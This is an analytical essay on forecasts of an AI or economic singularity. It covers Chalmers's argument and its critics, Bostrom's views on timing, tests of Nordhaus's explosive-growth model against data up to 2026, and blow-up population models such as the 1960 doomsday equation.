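The most careful statement of the step from human-level AI to superintelligence comes from the philosopher David Chalmers. Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), used "AI" for human-level artificial intelligence, "AI+" for intelligence greater than that of any human, and "AI++" for superintelligence. His argument runs as follows:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
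3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++ before too long.

Each line of the argument holds only "absent defeaters". Defeaters are things that would stop intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, and they could include a war, a ban or a lack of interest. Chalmers's time limits are also loose, since "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Somebody could accept the entire argument and still think superintelligence unlikely by 2050.

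For the first premise, Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine and that people will eventually be able to emulate it. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers should be able to produce it too.

The second premise depends on how people build the first human-level AI. If they use a method they can extend, they can build something smarter. They might, as Prinz (2012) mentions, simulate evolutionary pressure for more intelligent machines or adjust learning algorithms to make them more powerful. Copying a human brain would be less helpful, since even a perfect copy would only have human-level intelligence. To surpass human intelligence, engineers would have to run the copy faster or learn how to redesign it.

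The third premise repeats Good's argument that a machine smarter than people can design an even smarter one. Prinz describes this as a simple induction, in which each degree of intelligence leads to the next.

The induction has a gap, because the steps could shrink. Suppose each generation designs a successor 10% more capable than itself. Capability passes ten times its starting value after 25 generations and a thousand times after 73. If the gain instead halves each generation, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, every generation still designs a smarter one, but capability never rises more than about 22% above its starting value.

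To close the gap, Chalmers needs his proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He supports it by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. Their abilities differed little on any scale that includes mice and superintelligences, but Turing helped to invent the computer and the average person invented nothing comparable. The example is suggestive, but Turing worked on a new problem with many easy discoveries left, so it doesn't show that later designers would get equally large returns.

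Chalmers knew the thesis was the weak point and suggested that denying it was perhaps the most promising way to resist his argument. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers (2012) answered 26 commentaries on the article and expressed mild disappointment that none had concentrated on the thesis.

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present the argument in a talk. Writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he made the more basic complaint that Chalmers refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++. The written article does rank them against human intelligence but leaves intelligence itself largely undefined.

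Chalmers also has a version that avoids the problem by replacing intelligence with programming ability. People may be able to create systems that program better than people do, and those systems could create still better programmers. If programming ability goes along with other reasoning abilities, those abilities will improve too. MIRI finds this version more plausible than Bostrom's. It is also easier to test, because researchers can check whether systems that program better can build even better ones, and whether skills such as planning and persuasion improve at the same time.

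### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) challenged the assumption about growth. He defined the hypothesis as the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He argued that this claim rests on "undersupported growth assumptions", and that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom provides the missing support. In an earlier draft, Thorstad (2022) had called the assumptions "implausible". The published claim is weaker, since it requires only that supporters have failed to make their case.

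One of his reasons is that good ideas become harder to find, much as Paul Allen argued about brain research. Thorstad's main example is the computer chip. The industry needed about eighteen times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s to keep chip density doubling on schedule.

According to a forum *Summary* of Thorstad's paper, Bostrom's illustration assumes that capability doubles every 18 months with constant effort, and Thorstad sees no good reason to grant this. The chip industry achieved steady doublings only by greatly increasing its effort, which counts against the illustration.

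But the same figures support a reply, because research effort rose only eighteenfold over forty years, while doubling every two years multiplies chip density by about a million. If effort had grown as fast as density, the doublings would probably have come faster and faster. In Bostrom's formula, AI could supply that growth in effort, because more capable AI means more research. In his terms, chips' resistance to further improvement fell by a factor of about 55,000 over the period, which is less than the factor of a million his assumption implies but still very large.

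Thorstad answers that a million times as much hardware doesn't mean a million times as much intelligence. In chess and several other fields, performance has risen roughly linearly while the computing power behind it grew exponentially. On that measure, each new gain has taken more effort than the last, which would put AI nearer the right-hand column of the table than the left.

The measure is open to dispute, however. In chess ratings, every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against the same opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in odds. Neither rating nor odds is obviously the correct measure of intelligence. Measured returns to AI research are better evidence than arguments about chips and chess, which can't settle the matter.

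Thorstad's objection about bottlenecks is that research needs many things at once, so the slowest part limits the whole. Suppose 80% of the time in a research project goes on thinking and programming and 20% on waiting for experiments. If AI did the thinking and programming instantly, the project would still take a fifth of the time. *Review of Superintelligence* gives a real example from biology. Some researchers expected computer models to replace experiments, but more complex predictions needed more experiments to check them.

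MIRI accepts that this could happen. If a discovery requires a huge particle accelerator, for example, building it may take longer than all the thinking. But MIRI also points out that an AI that thought a million times faster than a person could do about 115 years of intellectual work in an hour. Such a machine could plan its experiments much more carefully and need fewer of them. AI research may also have milder bottlenecks than physics, since most of its experiments run on computers, although those computers are expensive and in limited supply. Even a fivefold speed-up would fit 25 years of progress into five.

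Thorstad, like Modis, doubts that very fast growth can last long enough, because growth usually slows as some resource runs short. Bostrom agrees that growth must end somewhere, but he puts the physical limit very high. Signals at the speed of light travel more than a million times faster than signals in nerves, and transistors switch more than a million times faster than neurons fire. Physics therefore leaves plenty of room above the human level, but electricity, chips or money could still run out before an AI used that room.

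Together, the objections make a fast transition much less certain than Bostrom's illustration suggests. They are weaker against superintelligence itself, because an AI could greatly outperform the best human minds without being orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person, and it could get there slowly. A forecaster who agrees with Thorstad should allow for a longer gap between AGI and superintelligence, perhaps of decades.

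### Bostrom on timing

Bostrom (2006) argued in *How long before superintelligence?*, first published in 1998, that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of this century, or by about 2033.

He was more cautious in 2014. In *Superintelligence*, he reported an expert survey with a median estimate of 2040 for human-level AI, but he thought the experts had given too little probability to later dates. A 10% chance of having no human-level AI by 2075, or even by 2100, seemed too low to him. He was more confident than the experts that superintelligence would follow soon after human-level AI. He concluded from the surveys only that human-level AI had a "fairly sizeable chance" of arriving by mid-century, not that it was likely.

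Bostrom's main recent work on timing, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), is about when superintelligence should arrive rather than when it will. He considers only the interests of people who already exist, and compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, which is ordinary ageing and disease. He responds to the warning that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence by writing that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies" (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 445*).

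A simple calculation shows why he is willing to accept so much risk. Suppose a person can expect 40 more years of life without superintelligence and 1,000 more years with a safe one. If every year counts equally, building superintelligence increases that person's expected lifespan as long as the chance of immediate death is below 96%. In his more complicated models, Bostrom discounts the future, gives less weight to each additional year of a very long life, and accounts for the time that waiting gives researchers to make AI safer. He still finds that a high risk of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

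In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom warns readers not to fixate on the specific numbers. He also says he left out the impersonal view, on which the aim is to minimise the risk to humanity's entire future. That view could favour a much longer delay, since it counts all the people who might live later.

For many of the values Bostrom tries, the best plan is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before deploying it fully, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In his 2014 formula, the time between human-level AI and superintelligence depends on effort and resistance, and the 2026 plan adds people's decision about whether to wait. A deliberate pause is therefore one of the defeaters that Chalmers allowed for.

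## Nordhaus's definition and his tests of economic growth

Bostrom's thresholds compare machines with minds, and nobody has agreed on how to measure a mind. William Nordhaus, a Nobel-winning economist at Yale, instead uses economic growth, which governments already measure. He describes a boundary in the progress of information technology and AI beyond which growth climbs steeply as one improvement sets off others across the economy. To put a date on this, he set the threshold at growth of 20% a year. He chose that number, as Kurzweil chose his factor of a billion, but anyone can use the national accounts to check whether growth has reached it.

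Nordhaus left computers out of the definition because US productivity growth peaked in the 1950s and then slowed, even though the price of a standard computation fell by an average of 53% a year between 1940 and 2014. He writes that "the economy does not run on bits alone". People also want food and houses, which take land, energy and workers to produce. Economists therefore weight each product by what people spend on it, so a product that improves enormously but takes 2% of spending has little effect on the total.

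Growth is also a separate question from AGI. Herbert Simon, a pioneer of computer science and economics, wrote in 1965 that computers would be able to do anything a person can do "in our time", but he didn't expect productivity to accelerate much. Nordhaus thinks Simon was wrong to combine these two predictions. If machines could do everything people do, productivity would probably accelerate a great deal, and Nordhaus built a model to show why.

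### How easily computing replaces everything else

The model depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose the price of computing halves relative to that of labour. If firms respond by using twice as much computing per worker, computing keeps the same share of their spending, and the elasticity is one. If they more than double their use, the elasticity is above one and computing takes a growing share. If they less than double it, the elasticity is below one and the share shrinks, even though firms use more computing per worker.

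Growth also depends on how consumers divide their spending between products. The economist William Baumol argued that industries with slow productivity growth become relatively expensive and take up a growing share of spending, which slows overall growth. This effect is known as Baumol's disease. Nordhaus calls the opposite case, in which spending moves towards the industries that improve fastest, "growth euphoria". He looked for it in 89 categories of US consumer spending from 1929 to 2012 but found slight Baumol's disease instead. The categories whose prices fell fastest lost a little of their share of spending, which slowed total growth by about 0.1% a year.

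Even a strong shift in spending toward the fastest-growing categories of consumption wouldn't bring a singularity, because total consumption can't keep growing faster than its fastest-growing category. In Nordhaus's analysis, growth can rise without limit only if information replaces other inputs in production.

### The growth model

The model has two inputs. Information capital, such as computers and software, improves at a constant rate, and people can build more of it. Labour stands for everything else, and is either fixed or grows slowly. People consume part of the economy's output and invest the rest in more information capital. Growth in any year is then

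growth of output = α × (improvement of capital + growth in the amount of capital) + (1 − α) × growth of labour

where α is capital's share of national income. As capital becomes better and more plentiful, the elasticity decides what happens to α.

With an elasticity below one, capital's share shrinks towards zero. Growth ends up equal to the growth of labour, so income per person stops rising however fast computers improve. With an elasticity of exactly one, the share stays constant and growth settles at a steady rate. If capital's share is one third, labour is constant and capital improves by 10% a year, that rate is 5%.

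With an elasticity above one, capital's share climbs towards 100%, and the scarcity of labour matters less and less. People then invest part of what information capital produces in more information capital, and each new unit is better than last year's, so growth speeds up even though the rate of improvement stays constant.

Nordhaus simulated an economy with an elasticity of 1.25, constant labour and capital that improves by 10% a year. Growth passes 20% a year at about the time capital's share of income passes 80%, and after about 70 years it exceeds 200% a year, the top of his chart. Workers' share of income falls towards zero, but total income rises so fast that wages are also growing by 200% a year by year 80.

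Reaching the threshold takes so long because capital's share of income rises slowly. At an elasticity of 1.25, each doubling of effective capital per worker (the amount of capital multiplied by its quality) raises the ratio of capital's income to labour's by only about 15%. Moving capital's share from 35% to 80% takes more than 14 doublings, and at an elasticity of 1.05 it would take about 60. An economy can therefore have an elasticity above 1, which eventually produces explosive growth, and still be well over a century from the threshold.

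### Faster growth without an asymptote

Once capital's share is close to 100%, output is proportional to effective capital, and the growth equation becomes

growth of output = h − δ + s × (Y/K)

Here h is the rate at which capital improves, δ is the rate at which it wears out, s is the share of output that people invest, and Y/K is output per unit of capital. Because every unit of capital keeps improving, Y/K grows exponentially at the rate h. The growth rate of output therefore rises without limit, which Nordhaus calls "unbounded" growth.

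Output itself stays finite. If b is the part of growth that comes from investment at the start, the equation gives

Y(t) = Y(0) × exp[(h − δ)t + (b/h)(e^(ht) − 1)]

This is doubly exponential growth, so it has a finite value for every t and no vertical asymptote. The table shows such an economy from when its growth reaches 20% a year, half from better capital and half from more capital. Capital improves by 10% a year and never wears out, and the rates are continuously compounded.

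| Years after growth reaches 20% | Growth rate | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1 |
| 10 | 37% | 15 |
| 20 | 84% | 4,400 |
| 30 | 211% | 3.9 billion |
| 40 | 556% | 10²⁵ |

No real economy could reach the last figure, and Nordhaus says there is no need to push the model to its "absurd limit".

Nordhaus resists the idea that a shortage of resources must stop the acceleration early. He notes that the energy needed for one computation has fallen by a factor of about ten trillion since ENIAC, a 1940s computer. This argument works well for computing but less well for steel or food.

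The exact threshold matters less here than it did for Kurzweil. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, sets the threshold at 30% growth in world output, but in the table's economy, growth passes 30% only seven years after it passes 20%.

A vertical asymptote would require capital to improve faster as output grew. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy where this happens. Production generates data that makes AI more productive, and growth explodes within a finite time. Nordhaus's model contains no intelligence explosion, because it assumes a rate of improvement and machines don't speed up the design of better machines.

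### The six tests

An economy on the explosive path should show certain signs before growth reaches 20%, and Nordhaus looked for them in US data. According to Futurism, two of the seven tests in the 2015 version of his paper were positive. The 2017 draft has six tests, and two are positive. Nordhaus (2021), the journal version, still concludes that the singularity is not near but calls this conclusion "tentative". The figures below come from the 2017 draft.

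One positive test is capital's share of national income, which Nordhaus counts as all income except workers' pay. Since 2000 it had been rising by about 0.47 percentage points a year. Extended in a straight line, that trend reaches 80% in about 2100, give or take 20 years. The draft's summary table gives "100 years", but the date of 2100 implies a starting share of about 40%, which would take 85 years to reach 80%. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum discussion of the journal version, also gives the result as no singularity before 2100.

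In the model, however, capital's share should rise faster as growth picks up, rather than in a straight line. If we start the model with a share of 40% that is rising by 0.47 points a year, and keep the elasticity at 1.25, the share reaches 80% after roughly 60 years, in the late 2070s. This is earlier than Nordhaus's date but still long after 2050. To reach 80% by 2050, the share would have to rise by about 1.5 points a year from 2026, three times as fast as the old trend. Nordhaus also warns that part of the recorded rise may be due to housing or mismeasurement.

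The other positive test is information capital's share of all capital. Software, research and other intellectual property grew from 4.6% of private capital in 1990 to 6.4% in 2012, while computers and other information equipment fell from 4.5% to 3.7%. At the average growth rate since 1960, information capital would take more than a century to reach 80% of all capital.

The most direct test is growth in total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain. This growth should rise as a singularity approaches. In the United States it was only 1.0% a year from 2000 to 2014.

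Some people in Silicon Valley, including Google's chief economist Hal Varian, argued that the official figures miss much of the value of new technology. Nordhaus tested this by looking at the industries that buy computers. If statisticians had badly underestimated how much computers were improving, an airline that used them would seem to produce much more from the same inputs each year, so its measured productivity would surge. He found no general surge in productivity between 1987 and 2014. The computer industry itself stood out, but its productivity growth slowed from 11.0% a year before 2000 to 4.5% afterwards.

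This test can't measure benefits that go straight to consumers, so Nordhaus estimated those separately. Consumers' purchases of information technology were about 2.5% of US output. He wrote that underestimating productivity growth in these products by 10% a year would lower the figure for the whole economy by 0.025% a year, but the correct product is 0.25%. An understatement of that size is noticeable next to growth of 1.0%, but it is too small to conceal growth rising toward 20%.

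Nordhaus's test of the ratio of capital to output was also negative. The ratio fell by 0.2% a year between 2000 and 2012, although he expected it to rise faster and faster. Information equipment grew by 3.9% a year relative to output, but it was too small a part of total capital to raise the overall ratio.

For the elasticity, Nordhaus calls the evidence ambiguous. The published estimates he cites range from 0.7, for US manufacturing, to about 1.25. His own estimate for US business from 1948 to 2014 is 1.08 if technology favours neither capital nor labour, and 0.66 if he allows it to favour one of them steadily over time. His growth model assumes that all technical progress improves capital, which is a steady bias of just this kind. The lower estimate is therefore the one that fits the model, and it's on the wrong side of one. (With a correction for errors that persist from year to year,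 it rises to 0.75 and is no longer clearly different from one.)

The results for information capital alone are more favourable. For 1929 to 2015, Nordhaus calculated an elasticity of 1.57 for information equipment and 3.46 for intellectual property. After 2000, the elasticity for information equipment fell to 0.71, but the one for intellectual property stayed above one, at 1.28.

### The tests on data to 2026

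Much of this evidence was already old when the journal version came out. In *Data and Code for: Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2021), the capital stock workbook dates from June 2014. Nordhaus updated the productivity workbooks in 2019, but that was still before the AI investment boom.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now repeats three of the six tests every month. Its *Tracking the economic singularity* includes them among 12 indicators, which the lab last updated on July 1, 2026.

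| Test | Nordhaus's result | Stanford Digital Economy Lab, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity above one | Ambiguous | Left out as too hard to track |
| Productivity growth rising | Negative | Neutral: no break from recent levels |
| Capital's share of income rising | Positive: 80% around 2100 | Strong: still rising |
| Capital–output ratio rising ever faster | Negative | Left out because the expected direction is unclear |
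| Information capital's share rising | Positive: more than 100 years away | Mild to strong, depending on the measure |
| Rapid growth hidden by mismeasurement | Negative | Left out for lack of regular data |

The lab fits a trend to each indicator up to 2019, then simulates how the indicator would have moved if that trend had gone flat in 2010. It calls the evidence "strong" if the latest figures fall in the top 5% of the simulations, and "mild" if they fall in the next 15%. An indicator can therefore be rated strong just by continuing to rise at its old pace. In its note on capital's share, the lab writes that the historical upward trend continues, but doesn't mention any acceleration. The continuation of a trend is no reason to bring Nordhaus's date of 2100 forward.

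The lab rates two of the 12 indicators as strong, four as mild and six as neutral. If every trend had gone flat in 2010, we would expect two or three to reach at least a mild rating by chance. Six did, but several of the indicators measure overlapping things, so they don't count as six separate pieces of evidence. The lab sees "no decisive evidence of transformation at present".

The clearest change since Nordhaus wrote is in information equipment. He found its share of capital falling after 1990. The lab, which measures it as a share of business equipment, reports that it has recovered to levels last seen in the early 2000s. So far, investment in computing has made up for an earlier decline but has not raised the share to a new high. Software and research together continue to make up a growing share of business capital.

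Dropping the capital–output ratio also changes the tally, because one of Nordhaus's negative results should count as ambiguous. The lab argues that some kinds of capital may accumulate early in the transition, but that each unit of capital should eventually produce increasing output, which would make the ratio fall. Nordhaus's own equation supports this, since Y/K rises at the rate h in his limiting case and K/Y therefore has to fall. Even if we measure capital by its quality as well as its amount, the ratio eventually levels off. The slow fall he found is therefore weak evidence against a singularity.

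Productivity is the most disputed of the tests. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that the economist Torsten Slok saw no sign of AI in the employment, productivity or inflation figures. Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, argued that the take-off in productivity was "finally visible". He pointed to revised official figures, which cut the number of jobs the US economy had added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000. If output keeps growing while firms hire far fewer people, output per worker must be rising faster. Fortune also reported that Stephen Brown of Capital Economics saw the same pattern in the information and communication industries, where output rose in the third quarter of 2025 although employment fell.

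Five months later, Brynjolfsson's own lab still rated labour productivity growth as neutral. Both positions can be right, because a real improvement over a year or two can stay within the range of past variation. Output per worker also rises when there is more equipment per worker, and new data centers count as equipment. *America's Economic Engine Is Still Running*, an account of the annual productivity release on the local blog Wichita Liberty, reports that more of US growth in 2025 came from added labour and capital and less from efficiency.

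AI's effect on output is hard to see partly because people use it for only a small share of their work. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* cites estimates that generative AI was used in 4.1% of US working hours in late 2024 and 5.7% by mid-2025. If AI made those hours 20% more productive, the increase in use would have added about 0.3% to output. Revisions to the output data could easily hide a change of that size, and growth would have to be many times larger to meet Nordhaus's definition.

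### Hanson's criticism of the model

In *Failed Singularity Model*, the economist Robin Hanson wrote that the data had rejected four of the six predictions of Nordhaus's model, and that the best estimates of the elasticity were below one. He added that this was far from the only possible economic model of a singularity, and asked whether anyone could find a simple one that fitted the data better.

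His count is a little harsh, because the capital–output test may have had the wrong sign from the start. But his logic is right. When a model fits the past badly, there is less reason to trust its forecast for 2100, or its prediction that no singularity will happen before then, since one might come about in a way the model leaves out.

Hanson had already described a world economy with two modes in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998). In the slow mode, people's reluctance to wait for rewards limits investment. In the fast mode, only the world's wealth limits it. He thought historical trends might bring the switch in about a century and a half. In the model of Farboodi and colleagues, explosive growth doesn't require an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above one at any particular moment, because AI takes over one task after another until capital can replace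 labour in general. An economist who tested that economy early on could find an elasticity below one and wrongly conclude that growth would not become explosive.

Nordhaus anticipated part of this. He describes a race between machines that take over existing tasks and people who invent new ones, an idea he takes from the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. As long as people win the race, computers remain tools that make workers more productive. If an aircraft needs one pilot instead of two, he notes, output per pilot doubles, but if it needs none, output per pilot becomes infinite. Superintelligent machines could also take over automation itself, and might then automate tasks faster than people could create new ones. His formal model can't represent that shift because it uses a single constant elasticity.

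The best defence of the tests is that some of them don't depend on the model. Whatever its cause, growth of 20% a year would have to appear in the output figures, and unless the workforce grew about as fast, it would also appear in output per worker. The Stanford lab kept the productivity test and discarded those that depend more on the model, for both practical and theoretical reasons. A different model might change how early the signs appear.

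### Would the tests give any warning?

Nordhaus says his tests can give "early warning signs". He expects machines to take over workers' share of national income slowly enough for people to plan for it, as happens in his simulation, where capital's share takes decades to reach 80%.

Suppose that AI remains a tool for workers until 2035 and then, within a few years, becomes able to replace most of them. The elasticity would jump, but data up to 2034 might look much like the data Nordhaus used. He accepts that there is no reason for the elasticity to stay constant. Commenters in *Are we approaching the singularity?* similarly complained that he relies on a fairly small amount of short-term data and a model that makes strong assumptions about what technological change looks like.

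Official figures also arrive late and change afterwards. The revision that encouraged Brynjolfsson came after 2025 had ended and cut the first estimate of that year's job gains by more than two thirds. An economy growing at 20% a year would be about a fifth larger by the time statisticians had a full year of data.

One reply is that even very capable AI would need chips, power stations and, for physical work, robots. Building them would show up in investment and energy figures before the whole economy took off. The Stanford lab watches energy for this reason. In July 2026 it found electricity generation growing slightly faster than its historical average and total energy use growing at a normal rate. But this kind of warning might come only a few years ahead. Nordhaus's estimate of decades depends on his elasticity of 1.25, and it would be shorter if machines could replace workers more easily.

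Interest rates could give an earlier sign, because they depend on what people expect. Someone who expects to be far richer in ten years has less reason to save today and will demand a higher return for doing so. If many people came to expect explosive growth, real interest rates would rise before the growth began. An undated version of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's tracker classifies the evidence from ten-year rates as neutral, while the version of July 1, 2026 classifies it as mild. Both describe rates as elevated but not decisively outside their historical range. Heavy government borrowing can also push real rates up, so their present level could have nothing to do with AI. Rates also won't give early notice of a sudden change that investors don't expect.

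The slow record may matter even if the model is wrong. One commenter in the forum discussion argued that periods of acceleration tend to persist, as do periods without it. After about 40 years of relative stagnation, he expected the lull to continue and to delay any singularity by at least 20 to 40 years compared with a simple projection of long-run history. Based on such economic arguments alone, he put the chance of a singularity by 2100 below 50%, but he still gave "a meaningful probability" to one soon. Nordhaus gave no probability for 2050 or any other date.

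## The vertical-asymptote definition and the dates it has produced

A curve with a vertical asymptote reaches infinity on a date set by its own equation, so this definition needs no chosen threshold like Kurzweil's factor of a billion or Nordhaus's growth of 20% a year. The most famous such date is Friday, 13 November 2026, when world population was predicted to become infinite. The population is still finite about a month before that date, as Li, Gao and colleagues note in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026).

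### How a curve reaches infinity

Most models with an asymptote use the equation

dA/dt = k × A^r

where A is the quantity that grows, k is a constant, and the power r sets how strongly the size of A feeds back into its growth. The growth rate is dA/dt divided by A, which is k × A^(r−1). If r is 1, the growth rate is constant and the curve is exponential. If r is 2, the growth rate doubles whenever A doubles, so each doubling takes half as long as the last.

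To find the date of the asymptote, we can add up the time A needs for each small gain as it climbs from its starting value A₀. The total time to reach a level A is

t = [A₀^(1−r) − A^(1−r)] ÷ [k(r − 1)]

When r is above 1, the exponent 1 − r is negative, so the term A^(1−r) shrinks towards zero as A grows. Even an endless climb therefore takes only a finite time:

t* = A₀^(1−r) ÷ [k(r − 1)] = 1 ÷ [(r − 1) × g]

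where g is the growth rate at the start. When r is 1 or less, the time needed increases without limit as A rises, and the curve has no asymptote. The table shows what this means for a quantity that starts out growing at 2% a year.

| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Time until infinity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% longer | Never |
| 1 | The same | Never |
| 1.1 | 7% shorter | 500 years |
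| 1.5 | 29% shorter | 100 years |
| 2 | 50% shorter | 50 years |
| 3 | 75% shorter | 25 years |

Small differences in r move the date by decades or centuries. An economy that grew at 3% a year in 2026 would need an r of about 2.4 to reach infinity by 2050. The formula also gives a latest date for anything that grows at least as fast as the equation. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) uses it this way for self-improving AI.

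Papers on AI research often use r for a different quantity. Li and colleagues define r as the ratio λ/β, where λ measures the returns to research effort and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The power in the equation is then 1 + β(r − 1). Both versions of r have their threshold at one, but above it they can differ. A ratio of 1.4 gives a power of 1.4 if β is 1, but 1.8 if β is 2, which halves the time to the asymptote.

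### Doomsday in November 2026

The 2026 date comes from *Doomsday* (Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), a short article in *Science* from the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois. *Doomsday* argues that in most animal populations, crowding makes individuals compete and slows growth. People can communicate and cooperate, so they behave more like a single player in a game against nature, and a larger population might play that game better. The paper therefore assumes that the growth rate rises with population.

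They fitted this assumption to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and got

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ ÷ (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. In terms of the blow-up equation, r is about 2.01. The typical gap between the curve and the data was only 7%. A point 87% of the way through 2026 falls on 13 November, but the fit had a margin of error of five and a half years either way, so the exact day was partly a joke.

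The article was also partly serious. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Napoleon could have predicted doomsday to within 30 years, and Charlemagne to within 300, from the figures available at the time. They argued that technology had always fed the growing population, so people would not starve but be "squeezed to death". Their prediction held only if growth continued as it had for two thousand years, and they wanted governments to prevent doomsday by roughly halving the birth rate.

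They also ran the formula backwards. It put the first human about 200 billion years ago, although the highest estimate they knew for the age of the universe was 24 billion years. They explained that the formula shouldn't be expected to hold in the distant past because it assumes people who can communicate, but its projections into the future need the same caution.

We can compare the formula with what happened. The last column gives the growth rate the formula requires in each year.

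| Year | Formula (billions of people) | Actual (billions of people) | Growth the formula requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% a year |
| 1974 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 1.9% |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 2.5% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 3.7% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | Just under 8 | 14% |

For more than thirty years after the article appeared, world population was above the curve. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that it was still above in 1994, halfway to the predicted doomsday. But population growth had already peaked at 2.1% a year around 1970, and from about 1980 the formula required a higher rate than that. The actual population fell below the curve in the second half of the 1990s.

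*End of the world in 2026?* dates the departure to around 2000 and blames the model for leaving out finite resources. But growth slowed mainly because people chose to have smaller families, not because of shortages. Birth rates fell while food supplies and life expectancy were rising. The model's creators had wanted roughly this outcome, but they expected it to take some deliberate system of control.

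The formula would have failed even without that choice, because it ignores the minimum time it takes to produce another person. About a quarter of all people are women of childbearing age, so growth of 14% a year would require each of them to have a baby about every two years, even if nobody died. By the start of 2025, the formula required growth of more than 50% a year, or about two babies a year for each of these women.

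### More people, more ideas

In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer gave the standard explanation for the good fit over two thousand years. According to Toby Ord's paper *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Kremer looked at population estimates covering the last million years and found that the population's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size.

Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, sets out Kremer's model in three steps:

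1. Output depends on technology, A, and population, L, through the formula Y = Y₀(A × L)^(1−α), where α is between 0 and 1. Doubling the population therefore less than doubles output.
2. Income per person stays at subsistence level. Whenever better technology raises output, the population grows until the gain per person has gone.
3. Technology improves at a rate proportional to the number of people, because a larger population has more inventors, and each new idea builds on existing ones. As an equation, dA/dt = B × L × A, where B is a constant.

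Together these give dL/dt = [B(1 − α)/α] × L². The exponent is exactly 2, almost the same as the 2.01 that von Foerster and his colleagues had found from the data.

The pattern ended because the second step stopped holding. Once income rises well above subsistence and people respond by having fewer children, extra output no longer produces extra people, which breaks the loop from ideas to population to more ideas. The third step is also open to criticism, because many important inventions came from a few fairly small places, such as ancient Greece, Renaissance Italy and England during the industrial revolution, while far larger populations elsewhere invented less. A model that considers only population size can't explain this, although the differences might average out over thousands of years.

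An asymptote is possible without population growth. Sandberg describes an extension of the model in which capital and existing knowledge both contribute to new ideas. If their combined returns are high enough, technology can reach infinity in finite time with a fixed population. He adds that extremely rapid growth would become likely if "mental capital" could be copied, as AI might allow. Copying a program takes far less time than raising a child, so AI could restore the feedback loop that ended when people began having smaller families.

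### A second date, around 2052

Forty years after the doomsday article, the physicists Johansen and Sornette (2001) repeated the exercise with newer data and more series in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*. They concluded that world population, world output and several stock-market indices were all consistent with a singularity at about 2052, give or take ten years.

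The results behind that range vary widely. A simple curve of the von Foerster kind, fitted to population figures up to 1998, gave 2078. Johansen and Sornette added oscillations that speed up as the curve approaches the asymptote, to get a more definite date. Their best fit with oscillations gave 2056 and their second best gave 2079. They then repeated the fit on eight versions of the data, leaving out early or late figures or adding one for 1999. All but the version that stopped in 1970 gave broadly compatible results.

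The extra oscillations improve the fit, but they bring the number of adjustable values in the equation to seven. The authors mention the small number of data points. Their series had only three population figures before 1500, for the years 0, 1000 and 1250. They also note that statisticians had produced the figures for past centuries with some kind of regression model. A smooth curve fitted to such figures may partly reflect the method used to produce them, so a close fit to the ancient data deserves much less weight than a close fit to census results.

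The best fit to 210 years of the Dow Jones index gave a critical date of 2053, but this provides limited independent support for the date from population. Most of the fits to the index were discarded because some of their values fell outside the range considered reasonable. The two dates also refer to different events, since the population curve becomes infinite at its critical date, while the Dow curve stays finite and only its slope becomes infinite. The Dow curve predicted an index of 36,000 to 40,000 by 2018–2020, and the index first closed above 40,000 in May 2024.

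Johansen and Sornette knew that population growth had been slowing for thirty years. They argued that friction and limited size round off every real singularity, and that a slowdown that began about 80 years before the critical date affected only 4% of the two-thousand-year record. They took the slowdown as a sign that humanity had entered the transition to a "new regime".

This defence makes the theory hard to test, because both continued acceleration and a slowdown would count as support for it. The population curve has also forecast numbers badly. Their best fit implies more than 10 billion people in 2020, at least a quarter more than there were. The predicted date has moved as new data arrived. Figures up to 1958 gave 2026, while figures up to 1998 gave a date between 2052 and 2079. *End of the world in 2026?* finds that a curve with its asymptote around 2100 also fits reasonably well.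 So although one of these dates is close to 2050, that is very little evidence that anything will happen then.

### Two kinds of growth explosion

Population and output can both speed up without becoming infinite at a particular date. In *Economic growth under transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek distinguish two kinds of growth explosion, following a chapter by Aghion, Jones and Jones. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit, but output is finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, the growth rate rises so quickly that output becomes infinite at a finite date.

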